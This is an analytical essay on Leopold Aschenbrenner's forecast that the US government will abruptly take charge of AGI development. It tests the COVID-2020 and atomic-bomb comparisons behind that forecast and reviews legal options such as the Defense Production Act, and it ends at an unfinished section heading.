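# Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government will wake up to AGI, and the comparison with COVID in 2020

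## What Aschenbrenner predicted

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays about where artificial intelligence was heading. Most of it concerns technology, but one chapter predicts that the United States government (the "USG", in his abbreviation) would stay largely passive until advanced AI looked imminent, then mobilize abruptly, as it did over COVID in March 2020, and end up in charge of building the technology. The claim that passivity will give way to sudden mobilization is the wake-up thesis. He expected the government-led effort, The Project, to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

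Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that OpenAI fired him in April 2024, by his own account for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document. He then started an AI investment fund, which held $45 billion at its peak in July 2026 and lost most of it within days, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, in Hedgeweek, reports that he is now exploring plans to rebuild the fund. So he has a financial interest in the boom that his essays predict. He also predicts that the government will spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, which would be good for AI stocks.

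Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, including AI research. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the most capable humans. Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models.

### The argument in four links

The reasoning in Aschenbrenner's chapter *IV. The Project* can be divided into four steps, each of which depends on the one before, though he does not number them.

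1. AI capabilities keep leaping, and the leaps become visible to people outside the field.
2. Scientists, executives and officials reach a consensus that AGI is close, helped by frightening demonstrations.
3. Officials conclude that the technology is militarily decisive.
4. The government takes the helm.

The first step in his argument uses a method he calls counting the OOMs, or orders of magnitude, where one OOM is a tenfold increase. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* he adds up the sources of progress between GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and GPT-4 in 2023. Computing power for training had grown by about half an OOM a year, and better algorithms had added roughly another half. Models had also gained from "unhobbling", his term for changes, such as tools and step-by-step reasoning, that let a model use abilities it already has. Together these had taken models from about the level of a preschooler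 to that of a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027 and bring a second jump of the same size. The two yearly trends alone would give 10,000-fold growth over four years; the larger figure requires the more ambitious of his hardware cases, a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He conceded that labs were running out of internet text to train on, but thought they would probably find a way around it.

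Aschenbrenner predicted that chatbots would turn into agents that work like remote employees. This matters most for his political forecast, because an official who knows nothing about trend lines can still watch such an agent do a colleague's job.

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would soon follow AGI. Labs could run perhaps 100 million automated AI researchers, which might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He calls this an intelligence explosion. He names limited computing power for experiments as the most important constraint, and allows that the hardest parts of a researcher's job to automate could add a couple of years. If this is roughly right, a government that waits for AGI before reacting would have between months and a few years until superintelligence.

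On the second link, he expected opinion to shift as results came in, much as physicists came round to the possibility of an atomic bomb. He thought companies worth $10 trillion might make people take AI seriously, as the stock-market crash did with COVID. By 2024, AGI had already gone from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and international summits, and he called the government's engagement impressive for so early a stage. So the wake-up he predicted is a steep acceleration of engagement that had already begun.

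The third link is about what officials believe. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence would probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, that a lead of months could decide a military conflict, and that AGI belongs in a category with nuclear weapons rather than the internet. Whether or not he is right, the forecast depends on the Pentagon and Congress coming to agree with him. He argues at length for the military claim but says much less about why officials would accept it in time, beyond saying that it will become clear.

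He attaches no probability to any link. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he calls the story the single most likely scenario, but says that he has almost certainly got important parts wrong and that the error bars are very large. *The Project* is firmer. It calls the government project "inevitable" and leaves open when it starts, who joins and whether it is competent. These statements are consistent only if the project is inevitable on the condition that his view of the technology is right, as one of his sentences suggests ("If we are at all right about what we think we are building"). Even then, the whole chain is less likely than any one of its links. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41%.

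### The dates and the triggers

Aschenbrenner was unusually willing to put years on his steps.

| When | What he expected |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | Shocking advances; AI that beats PhDs at raw problem-solving; AI revenues of over $100 billion a year for big tech companies |
| 2026/27 | A somber mood in Washington, where people ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| 2027/28 | Models trained on clusters costing over $100 billion; agents that widely automate software engineering and other cognitive jobs |
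| "Late 26/27/28" | The Project under way |
| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion under way |
| By 2030 | Superintelligence |

The revenue milestone could mean the industry's total, but elsewhere in the series Aschenbrenner describes it as the point at which one big company, such as Google or Microsoft, earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. He got to mid-2026 by assuming a rate of $10 billion in early 2025 that doubles every six months, and called the extrapolation very naive. A tenfold rise at that pace takes about twenty months, so autumn 2026 would have been closer. The date of The Project is also loose: he writes "27/28" in the chapter's summary and "late 26/27/28" in the body. Under the looser wording, he would be clearly wrong only if 2028 ended without a government project.

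He also named events that might alarm the government. AI might help novices make biological weapons, or hack critical systems autonomously. These would be warning shots, meaning harmful or frightening events, short of catastrophe, that might change policy. The trigger he emphasized most was the discovery that the Chinese Communist Party had infiltrated American labs, which he thought fairly likely to be a major factor. In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the party within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026. But his list of frightening demonstrations ends with "something else entirely", so the absence of a particular incident doesn't count against his prediction.

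### What The Project would be

Aschenbrenner thought the government might nationalize AGI development by taking ownership of the companies or the industry, but he considered "a more suave orchestration" more likely. His comparison with the Manhattan Project was therefore not a literal prediction that scientists would be on a government payroll. *Situational Awareness* sketches several possible arrangements. The labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Cloud companies, labs and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts. Or the labs might "voluntarily" agree to merge, as they had "voluntarily" made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. The quotation marks around "voluntarily" are his, and suggest pressure to agree.

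Some features are the same in every version. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built in record time. Allied democracies would join. The government would reserve military uses for itself, but companies could later pursue civilian ones, as Boeing did when it used what it had learned from building bombers to develop the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner notes that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

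The two versions of The Project differ more than he acknowledges. Boeing and Lockheed Martin are separate firms that compete for contracts, answer to their own boards and sell the Pentagon what it orders. If OpenAI and Anthropic became contractors of that kind, the government would be a powerful customer, but the labs would stay separate and their chief executives would still run them. Much of his case for The Project supports only the other version, a merged lab at a guarded site where the government decides when to train the next model.

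### Why he thinks only a government could do it

His most concrete reason is espionage. A finished model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Labs also need to protect what Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, the methods for building the next model, which he considered as valuable as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. In 2024 he thought both were badly guarded. Google DeepMind, perhaps the most secure of the labs, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives a developer some chance of stopping theft by the most capable states. A security expert told him that even after a private crash program, China could probably steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that reducing the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project. Only a state can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with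 prison and guard data centers like military bases.

He also argues that a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security loses ground to its rivals, even though the country gains if every lab accepts it. That is a good argument for binding rules on all labs, but such rules would be much less drastic than a merger. The state's own record is not reassuring either. He admits that it is imperfect, and his list of successful intelligence operations includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

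Aschenbrenner's second reason is that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in existence, no chief executive or nonprofit board should control it. A company that did, he argues, might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US government, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". But in a footnote he writes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need employees to cooperate, because AI would already have automated most of their work. The same is true of a president whose orders go to AI systems instead of officers. The old checks rely on people who can refuse orders, and moving superintelligence into the government does not by itself keep those people in place.

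Aschenbrenner also worried about safety under time pressure. He thought commercial competition could push labs to race through the intelligence explosion, and he doubted that regulation could keep up with a situation that changes every week. In his example, someone must decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. The decision would have to be made quickly and on poor evidence. He was not confident that a government project would decide well, but he thought leaving it to startups was closer to "praying for the best".

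The last reason is international competition. He wanted the state to pool Western researchers and chips, protect data centers from sabotage or attack, and then enforce a nonproliferation regime that shared civilian benefits with countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects. He thought the United States could slow down for safety if it had a lead of one to two years, but not one to two months. The case for some government role is hardest to dispute here because companies cannot make or enforce treaties, although a state can do most of these things without running a lab.

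### Prediction and advocacy

Aschenbrenner twice states that his main claim is descriptive, namely that The Project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. He also makes the normative claim that The Project is the least bad option. Either claim could be true without the other. Washington might take over AI development and handle it disastrously, or leave the labs alone when it should have stepped in.

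In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner mixes predicting what the government will do with arguing for what it should do. He says the chapter is descriptive, but its longest part argues that the country will need the government and concludes that, of the available options, The Project is "the only sane one". Earlier, when describing the somber mood in Washington, he calls The Project "the necessary, indeed the only plausible, response", which combines a judgment about what ought to happen ("necessary") with one about what will ("plausible"). The second follows from the first only if the US government does what national security requires once the requirement is plain. He comes closest to stating this assumption when he tells libertarians that they may object on principle, but that he is sure "the men and women in DC" will see superintelligence as he does. Yet he also calls Washington "infamously dysfunctional"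 and expects it to be late and clumsy. Such a government could also fail to start The Project, or respond with something smaller.

Aschenbrenner's forecast could help bring about what it describes. He wanted the government to act earlier than he feared it would, and readers in Washington who accept that a state project is inevitable have less reason to look for alternatives. If the forecast came true partly because it influenced them, it would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of how governments behave without such influence.

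Apart from his argument that the government should act, Aschenbrenner offers fairly thin support for his prediction that it will. He reports that most of his friends in San Francisco found the idea obvious once they had considered it, but people who already expect superintelligence are a poor guide to how Congress will react. The rest of his support is historical, mainly the atomic bomb and COVID. In both cases, by his account, the US government ignored the danger until it was close and then responded with enormous force.

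## Does the COVID comparison hold?

Aschenbrenner based the comparison on his own memory of early 2020. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that in late February he despaired because the virus was spreading exponentially and almost nobody took it seriously. The mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Aschenbrenner bought masks and bet against the stock market. Within a few weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked with him at OpenAI, wrote that Aschenbrenner foresaw the lockdowns and the AI boom before most people, and apparently made a lot of money as a result.

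Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same course as COVID. He thinks nearly everyone will ignore its exponential growth until it frightens them, and that the reaction will then be "late, crude, blunt", but also enormous.

### Spring 2020 by date

The federal government had taken some action on COVID by early March 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, the health secretary declared a public health emergency effective January 27, and on February 24 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.25 billion in new money as part of a plan to spend about $2.5 billion on the virus. The House passed a funding bill by 415 votes to 2 on March 4, the Senate passed it by 96 to 1 the next day, and the president signed it on March 6 (White House, 2020). The bill provided $8.3 billion, according to KFF's *The U.S. Response to Coronavirus*, more than three times what the administration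 had planned to spend.

On March 13 President Trump declared a national emergency. On March 19 California's governor issued the first statewide stay-at-home order, and by early April most other governors had done the same. Congress passed three more laws in those weeks. The table uses the cost estimates in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary Effects of Laws Enacted in Response to the 2020 Coronavirus* (2020) and compares them with a GDP of about $21 trillion.

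| Signed in 2020 | Law | Added to the deficit over ten years | Running total as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | First emergency appropriation | $8 billion | 0.04% |
| March 18 | Families First Act (sick leave, food aid, Medicaid) | $192 billion | 1% |
| March 27 | CARES Act | $1,721 billion | 9% |
| April 24 | Further aid to small businesses and hospitals | $483 billion | 11% |

Aschenbrenner's "more than 10% of GDP" is therefore right if the April law counts. It is also right for the CARES Act alone at the $2.2 trillion that most news reports gave. The Washington Examiner's *Congressional scorekeeper estimates enacted pandemic relief bill will cost $1.8 trillion* (2020) explains that the $2.2 trillion figure is higher because it includes about $450 billion for emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, which the government expected to get back. Aschenbrenner uses "appropriated"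 loosely, since only about $500 billion of the total was appropriations in the strict sense. The rest was mostly benefits, support for loans, and tax cuts.

US GDP is now roughly $32 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), so the same share of GDP today would be about $3.7 trillion. Aschenbrenner predicts that Congress will find trillions of dollars for chips and power, which would be spending on about the scale of the COVID laws, though for a very different purpose.

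Congress's early steps on COVID were a poor guide to what followed. As of March 6, it had committed $8 billion to the response. Three weeks later it passed a law that cost over 200 times as much. Modest measures on AI therefore don't refute Aschenbrenner's prediction, but they don't support it either, since most small appropriations aren't followed by large ones.

### What delay costs

Suppose 1,000 people have a virus and the number doubles every three days. After two weeks, it has doubled about 4.7 times, which makes it about 25 times as large, or 25,000 people. If a shutdown stops the growth, a government that waits those two weeks has to deal with an epidemic 25 times as large. People wait because early case counts are small. An epidemic that reaches a million cases had about 40,000 two weeks earlier, and about 1,600, or one American in 200,000, two weeks before that.

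Even by Aschenbrenner's estimates, AI grows more slowly than COVID did in March 2020. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as he estimated, a 25-fold increase takes about 17 months, so a government could delay for more than a year and fall no further behind than it did in two weeks of March 2020.

A short delay would matter more if Aschenbrenner is right about the intelligence explosion. At his rate, ten years of algorithmic progress would increase effective compute 100,000-fold. If automated researchers made that progress in one year, effective compute would grow nearly sevenfold during a two-month delay. Effective compute is only a rough proxy for danger, and nobody knows how much of it separates a harmless system from a dangerous one.

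AI safety researchers argued about this in 2020, early in the pandemic. Some thought COVID had been a fairly easy test of how institutions would handle AI that improves gradually. Governments had earlier epidemics such as SARS to learn from and weeks of warning, yet many countries wasted February, and articles comparing the virus to flu appeared as late as March. One researcher replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for COVID, but it would be fast enough if the important decisions about AI stretched over years. He conceded, though, that AI might never produce a single crisis that forces quick decisions. This concession seems at least as important as the reply, because governments facing a slower threat have more time but are less often forced to decide anything.

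### Uranium, 1939 to 1941

In Aschenbrenner's other precedent, the atomic bomb, the US government took much longer to act. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted, warning that an atomic bomb might be possible. The government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium but then did little. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, waited months for a grant of $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. Aschenbrenner writes that the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but that the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Szilard believed that slow and short-sighted officials had delayed the project by at least a year.

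More than two years passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the full effort to build an atomic bomb. If officials took AGI seriously only once it existed, and then moved as slowly as the government did after that letter, superintelligence might arrive before The Project began.

The uranium case is relevant to a step in Aschenbrenner's argument that COVID can't test, where officials conclude that AI is militarily decisive. In 2020 they didn't need to see the virus as a weapon. Officials did have to be persuaded about the bomb in 1941, but physicists could estimate how much uranium it would need and how large the explosion would be. AI researchers can estimate future computing power by counting orders of magnitude, but they can't estimate from this how much of it would win a war. Europe was also already at war in 1941, and the United States joined in the same month that the full effort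 to build the bomb began.

Aschenbrenner also chose two cases in which the government eventually mobilized. A fair sample would include threats that experts warned about but the government did not mobilize against. The next pandemic is one candidate. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included about $30 billion to prepare for it, but that money had been cut by the time Congress passed a smaller version of the plan in 2022.

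### Three claims in one comparison

The comparison combines the claims that governments notice a growing threat before it is too late, then react on a huge scale, and react competently. Aschenbrenner asserts the first two but doubts the third. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and says whether its project will be competent may be the most important open question. Critics who point to the bungled parts of the COVID response are therefore attacking something he has already conceded. Their evidence weakens his case that The Project is desirable more than his prediction that it will happen.

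The weakest part of the prediction is its assumption that the government will notice, because harm from AI may be hard to count and to trace to AI. COVID deaths were countable, and doctors could usually attribute them to the virus. A mayor who doubted the models in early March could see full hospitals a few weeks later.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, develops this problem furthest in *Against Wake-Up Calls*. He criticizes anyone who expects a shock to make their preferred policy popular, not Aschenbrenner in particular. He first argues that near-misses don't serve as wake-up calls. If an AI agent orders a pathogen and the seller becomes suspicious at the last moment, the story may appear in a slide presentation but probably won't make national headlines. So if AI disasters become more likely over time rather than larger, the public may see nothing alarming until a very bad one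 happens.

The causes of a disaster also tend to become known late. An attack on the power grid by amateurs with a capable AI model could look just like one by skilled hackers. Congress would respond to the blackouts with new rules for power companies long before people asked how the hackers did it. Leicht points out that serious discussion of whether COVID had leaked from a laboratory, and what that would mean for prevention, began only years after the outbreak. Chinese infiltration of the AI labs, the trigger Aschenbrenner emphasized most, might also be discovered late, because competent spies try to avoid detection.

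The first big shock might also concern the wrong issue. A deepfake of a senior official could cause a stock-market panic, and Congress might then focus on fake videos. Leicht cites the reaction to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of how arbitrary these shocks can be, because he considers R1 a fairly marginal technical event. He thinks the first shock matters most because politicians form their positions then, and laws and loyalties are already in place when later shocks come.

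These are good reasons to doubt that a particular kind of incident will lead to a particular policy, but they are less damaging to Aschenbrenner, who didn't rely on harm alone. He also expected officials to notice enormous AI revenues and software agents doing their colleagues' jobs, and they could notice both without an investigation. The shock doesn't have to be technically important either. A marginal Chinese model that frightens Congress about China could do more to push it toward a national project than a serious accident at an American lab. But Leicht argues that the effect on jobs may be hard to notice, because employers may hire somewhat fewer people each year, without a sudden change in any one month that would make headlines.

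Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the essays in 2024 and thought governments might stay clueless for too long. He put the chance that Washington and Beijing would both understand the situation in time at no more than 70%, even if Aschenbrenner's timelines were roughly right, and worried that this was foolishly high. His estimate for Washington alone should be at least as high, since only one government would have to understand. He was doubtful because national security officials understand rivalry with a foreign country very well but may not recognize a danger that comes from their own country's computers. They could go on praising American competition until it was too late.

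People who build AI have continued to use the comparison. In February 2026, a viral essay by Matt Shumer likened the debate over AI and jobs to February 2020 (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the comparison at a company event on April 6, 2026 (transcript in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI*, 2026). He recalled that OpenAI's researchers had become obsessed with COVID by early February 2020, and that a journalist mocked them for putting copper or something similar on door handles. One cold night he walked through San Francisco for hours in a mask, watching people breathe in each other's faces in restaurants, and passed one other man in a mask. He said he had not felt that way so acutely again until now.

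Altman was explaining why OpenAI had just published proposals about superintelligence, and he said society had not absorbed what the models could already do. He wanted the debate to start early, close to the opposite of what happened in March 2020, because leaders with more time tend to make better decisions. He did not predict that the government would mobilize. His story is decent evidence that people inside the labs believe they see something others don't. But people who wrongly predict disasters also feel that nobody is listening, and Altman, like Aschenbrenner, may trust that feeling more because he was right once.

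### How far the scale carries over

Even a government that notices AGI in time may not react as strongly as it did to COVID. It could move so fast in 2020 partly because it had known tools. Closing schools and keeping sick people apart are very old measures, and governors had the legal authority to order them. The federal government mostly paid for the consequences of the shutdowns rather than ordering them. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, gave most adults a $1,200 tax credit and raised the federal share of Medicaid costs. It could write such provisions in days because the agencies that would carry them out already ran similar programs. Nobody has a comparable routine for taking charge of a frontier lab, and dozens of governors acting separately could not create The Project.

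Most of the COVID money was relief. Of the $1.7 trillion in the CARES Act, the Congressional Budget Office counted $27 billion, or about 1.6%, for vaccines, treatments and medical supplies, and $16 billion of that was for the national stockpile. So the 10% of GDP is evidence that Congress can send out a great deal of money in an emergency, but not that it will spend anything like that amount on building a technology. Relief also went to households and businesses in every district, whereas trillions for chips and power would go first to a small number of very rich companies.

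Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program announced on May 15, 2020, is a closer model for The Project. The government paid companies such as Moderna and Johnson & Johnson to develop vaccines, and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Pfizer accepted an advance order but paid for its own development. Regulators authorized the first vaccine in December, seven months after the announcement. The program is good evidence that Washington can run a fast technical project with private firms, and probably the best reply to people who remember only the failures of 2020.

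But Warp Speed resembles the version of The Project in which labs work for the government as Boeing does, not the one in which they merge. The companies gained a guaranteed customer and kept their own managers and scientists, and the government didn't ask Moderna to merge with Pfizer or move its researchers to a guarded site.

The Project might not need a reaction on the scale of the CARES Act. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that by the end of 2027 a unified national project could reach a scale of computing that Epoch had previously considered for the end of the decade. Such a project would cost a smaller share of GDP each year than NASA did during the Apollo program. NASA's share never reached 1%, so the project would cost less than $320 billion a year today, far below the trillions Aschenbrenner expects. This makes his prediction easier to believe, because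 Congress has spent at that rate without a national panic.

AI also differs from a virus in that it earns money for the people whom an alarmed government would restrain. The COVID lockdowns did hurt powerful industries, but Congress compensated many of them. Airlines got money for their payrolls, and small businesses got government-backed loans. A lab that expects to build the most valuable product in history would be much harder to compensate. Labs and chip companies would still welcome much of what Aschenbrenner predicts, because he expects the government to spend heavily on their industry. They have reason to lobby for that spending while opposing government control.

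### After the emergency

In 2022, two years before Aschenbrenner's essays, Nate Soares drew a much more pessimistic lesson from COVID. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In early 2021 he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to do everything they could to make governments sane about biological risks, as a practice run for AI. The test looked easy because a pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and the interests behind gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, were tiny compared with those behind AI. Yet by 2022, he wrote, their efforts had achieved approximately nothing. There was no global ban on gain-of-function research, and the US government was still funding it. He concluded that anyone who expects governments to become reasonable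 about AI after a warning shot has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence next time.

Commenters objected that he had generalized from one case. The US government reacted strongly to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Governments helped fix the Y2K bug, a date error that threatened computers at the turn of the millennium, and the Nunn-Lugar program helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons of mass destruction. One commenter suggested that the response depends on things like whether a threat could affect decision-makers personally, how sudden the harm is, and whether officials already have options at hand. Another said the only counterargument he had heard that seemed viable was that a government can be competent at a hard task and incompetent at an easier one, so some hope of sane behavior on AI, perhaps 10%, should remain. A third noted that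 campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major reform, so a year or two of failure on pandemics proved little. That is a fair point, but reform on that timescale could come too late if AGI is only a few years away.

A defender of Soares replied that he considered AI harder than any problem governments had solved, so matching their best past performance would not be enough. This is a dispute about competence, and Aschenbrenner could accept most of what Soares says. A government that spends trillions on an emergency and then does nothing about its possible causes fits Aschenbrenner's picture of a crude giant fairly well. It fits The Project less well, because that would have to hold Washington's attention for years.

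The commenters' examples also pose problems for Aschenbrenner. September 11 fits his pattern of sudden mobilization, but the mobilization came only after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people. Y2K and Nunn-Lugar don't fit the pattern, because officials acted before a disaster, through specific programs that cost far less than 10% of GDP. Fixing Y2K also didn't require the government to take over the computer industry.

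## Would an alarmed government take over the labs?

Even if Washington becomes convinced that AGI is close and militarily decisive, the government might not take charge of building it. Governments have left private companies to make many technologies they considered vital to war.

### A weapon or an input

The month after the essays appeared, one critic accepted Aschenbrenner's premises about investment, AGI and military competition but argued that they would also have implied a Manhattan Project for electricity. Electricity spread quickly and gave a huge advantage to countries that had it, and every factory that makes tanks or missiles runs on it. Yet its development was private and decentralized. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing, which armed forces buy as ordinary customers, and often not the largest ones.

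The critic argues that a state only has to guard the last few steps of production. For example, a rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the government oversees an unusually large share of their supply chain.

So the answer depends mainly on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a military result. The critic concedes that if AGI is like an oracle or an army that completes any task on command, governments will fight hard to lock everyone else out. But if people must combine it with tools, data and secret plans before it is useful in war, the Pentagon can buy the model and keep only its own additions secret. As evidence, the critic cites Aschenbrenner's own account of unhobbling, in which GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of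 real software tasks, but 14% to 23% with Devin, an agent program built around a model.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Devin's additions were general-purpose, and if labs build such additions into their products, those products will be nearly finished when they leave the lab. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's general-purpose models. It was therefore treating the models themselves as dangerous before anyone had built a military product on them.

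Aschenbrenner would answer the electricity argument by saying that nobody can steal a power grid by copying a file, and that a few months' lead in electricity never decided a war. This justifies The Project only if a stolen model is useful without much additional secret work, a lead of months is enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival, and separate labs can't protect their models even with government help. If any of these is false, the justification fails, but the argument still works as a prediction as long as officials believe all three.

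The claim about a lead of months is much more plausible for superintelligence than for AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability very suddenly and could undermine nuclear deterrence. With AGI, they write, a country might gain more from spreading it through the economy than from developing it first, as with electricity. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's timing because he wants The Project to begin before superintelligence exists. Officials would have to take over the labs because they expect AI to become a weapon, while its main benefits still seem to come from wide use.

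The claim about security also looks doubtful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the government could provide strong security to several labs, or require it and rely on their enormous commercial incentives to comply. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but foreign spies would also try harder to infiltrate it and might start earlier. The risk of espionage is therefore a fairly weak reason to merge the labs, though it is a good reason for the government to help protect them.

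### The range of state control

The US government has many options between leaving the labs alone and owning them. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 analysis from the research group Convergence Analysis, lists thirteen sets of these options and predicts that the government will use more of them as its security concerns grow. The table shows the main forms of control.

| Form of control | Legal power it needs | What it leaves to the company |
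|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | None | Every decision, including whether to keep its promises |
| Reporting and testing | The Defense Production Act for reports; probably a new law for compulsory tests | What to build and, unless a failed test blocks it, what to release |
| Security rules | Export-control law for foreign access; contract terms for defense suppliers; a new law to license or classify research generally | Ownership and management, but perhaps not its foreign staff and customers |
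| Procurement | Ordinary contracts, and money from Congress | The right to refuse or negotiate |
| Compelled contracts and allocation | The Defense Production Act, within disputed limits | Ownership, management and payment, but not the right to refuse |
| A single project | The labs' agreement, a new law, or a very broad reading of the Defense Production Act | Its shares and perhaps its civilian products, but not the decision to train the next model |
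| Ownership | Willing sellers, or a law and compensation | Nothing, though its shareholders get paid |

A government could also share in managing a company without owning it outright. *Soft Nationalization* mentions board seats and "golden shares", which carry a veto over major decisions. It cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies whose leadership the US government took over in 2008, and General Motors, where the government took a majority stake in 2009.

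*Soft Nationalization* considers full government ownership unlikely. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI labs were tightly integrated with the rest of their business. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. A president who tried to seize the labs without Congress might lose in court. When Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* notes that companies could also sue for compensation if very restrictive rules destroyed the value of their business.

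But these are mainly arguments against government ownership. Aschenbrenner didn't expect that either, although *Soft Nationalization* describes him as predicting that the government will nationalize all frontier research. The disagreement is about whether the labs would stay separate.

One commenter on *Soft Nationalization* raised a better objection to its forecast, arguing that a government extremely worried about superintelligence would find a way around many of the legal and economic obstacles. The reply was that control is different from ownership, and that Washington may want control only over things like cyberweapons and Chinese access. Officials might also need three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, and would try milder measures in the meantime. This reply seems right for a government that becomes alarmed gradually. It applies less to the abrupt panic that Aschenbrenner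 predicts, although even in the COVID panic of 2020 Washington mostly paid companies and left their managers in place.

The government might also take ownership of the labs for reasons unrelated to national security. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for public ownership if the labs fail financially. It also mentions proposals for the government to take some of the labs' stock, so that the gains don't all go to a few investors. Government ownership of shares for this reason would fit the word "nationalization" better than The Project does, but it would not be evidence for the wake-up thesis.

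### How the Defense Production Act could centralize AI

The Defense Production Act is the existing law that comes closest to letting a president centralize AI development without buying a lab. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains its powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Title VII lets the government collect information, and President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Title I is much stronger. It lets the president give defense orders priority, which the government does regularly, and require companies to accept contracts. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which is how the government rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War.

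*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government might use these powers to create a single project. The president would require companies to accept contracts for a national AGI effort and then direct computing power to it. If the project took enough of the country's chips and data centers, nobody outside it could train a frontier model, even though shareholders would still own the labs.

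The most important legal dispute is whether the government can demand a product a company doesn't already make. Anthropic sells access to its models, so an order for priority access would be routine. An order to retrain a model, or to build a new one jointly with a competitor, is harder to defend. Some federal agencies read the Act as allowing such orders, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly and didn't. The regulations let companies reject orders for things they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

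Courts may also hesitate because the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are skeptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording, and the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Forcing a company to retrain a model might also raise a free-speech claim if training decisions count as editorial choices. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that agencies need explicit authority from Congress to restrict frontier AI at its source, for instance by classifying research or limiting access to models.

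Still, the allocation clause is very broad, and Rozenshtein thinks it arguably favors the government when the dispute is only about the terms for supplying an existing model. Rationing chips also looks more like rationing aluminum than retraining a model does. The government may therefore have a stronger legal case for denying computing power to everyone else than for making researchers work for the project. The Act is also temporary. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, its latest extension ran through September, so a project lasting several years would need Congress to keep renewing it.

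A president might get most of what he wants without winning in court. Refusing an order is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Baker observes that a possible power can provide enough leverage to get a result without being used. The Pentagon relied on this kind of leverage when it threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in 2026, and the same leverage might lead labs to merge "voluntarily".

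Export controls raise similar questions. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether access to a model, as opposed to a particular output, fits the legal definitions the government relied on in June 2026. Anthropic nevertheless shut off both models for all its customers to comply. A weak legal basis may affect how long a control lasts more than whether the government can impose it.

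### Could the government run a lab?

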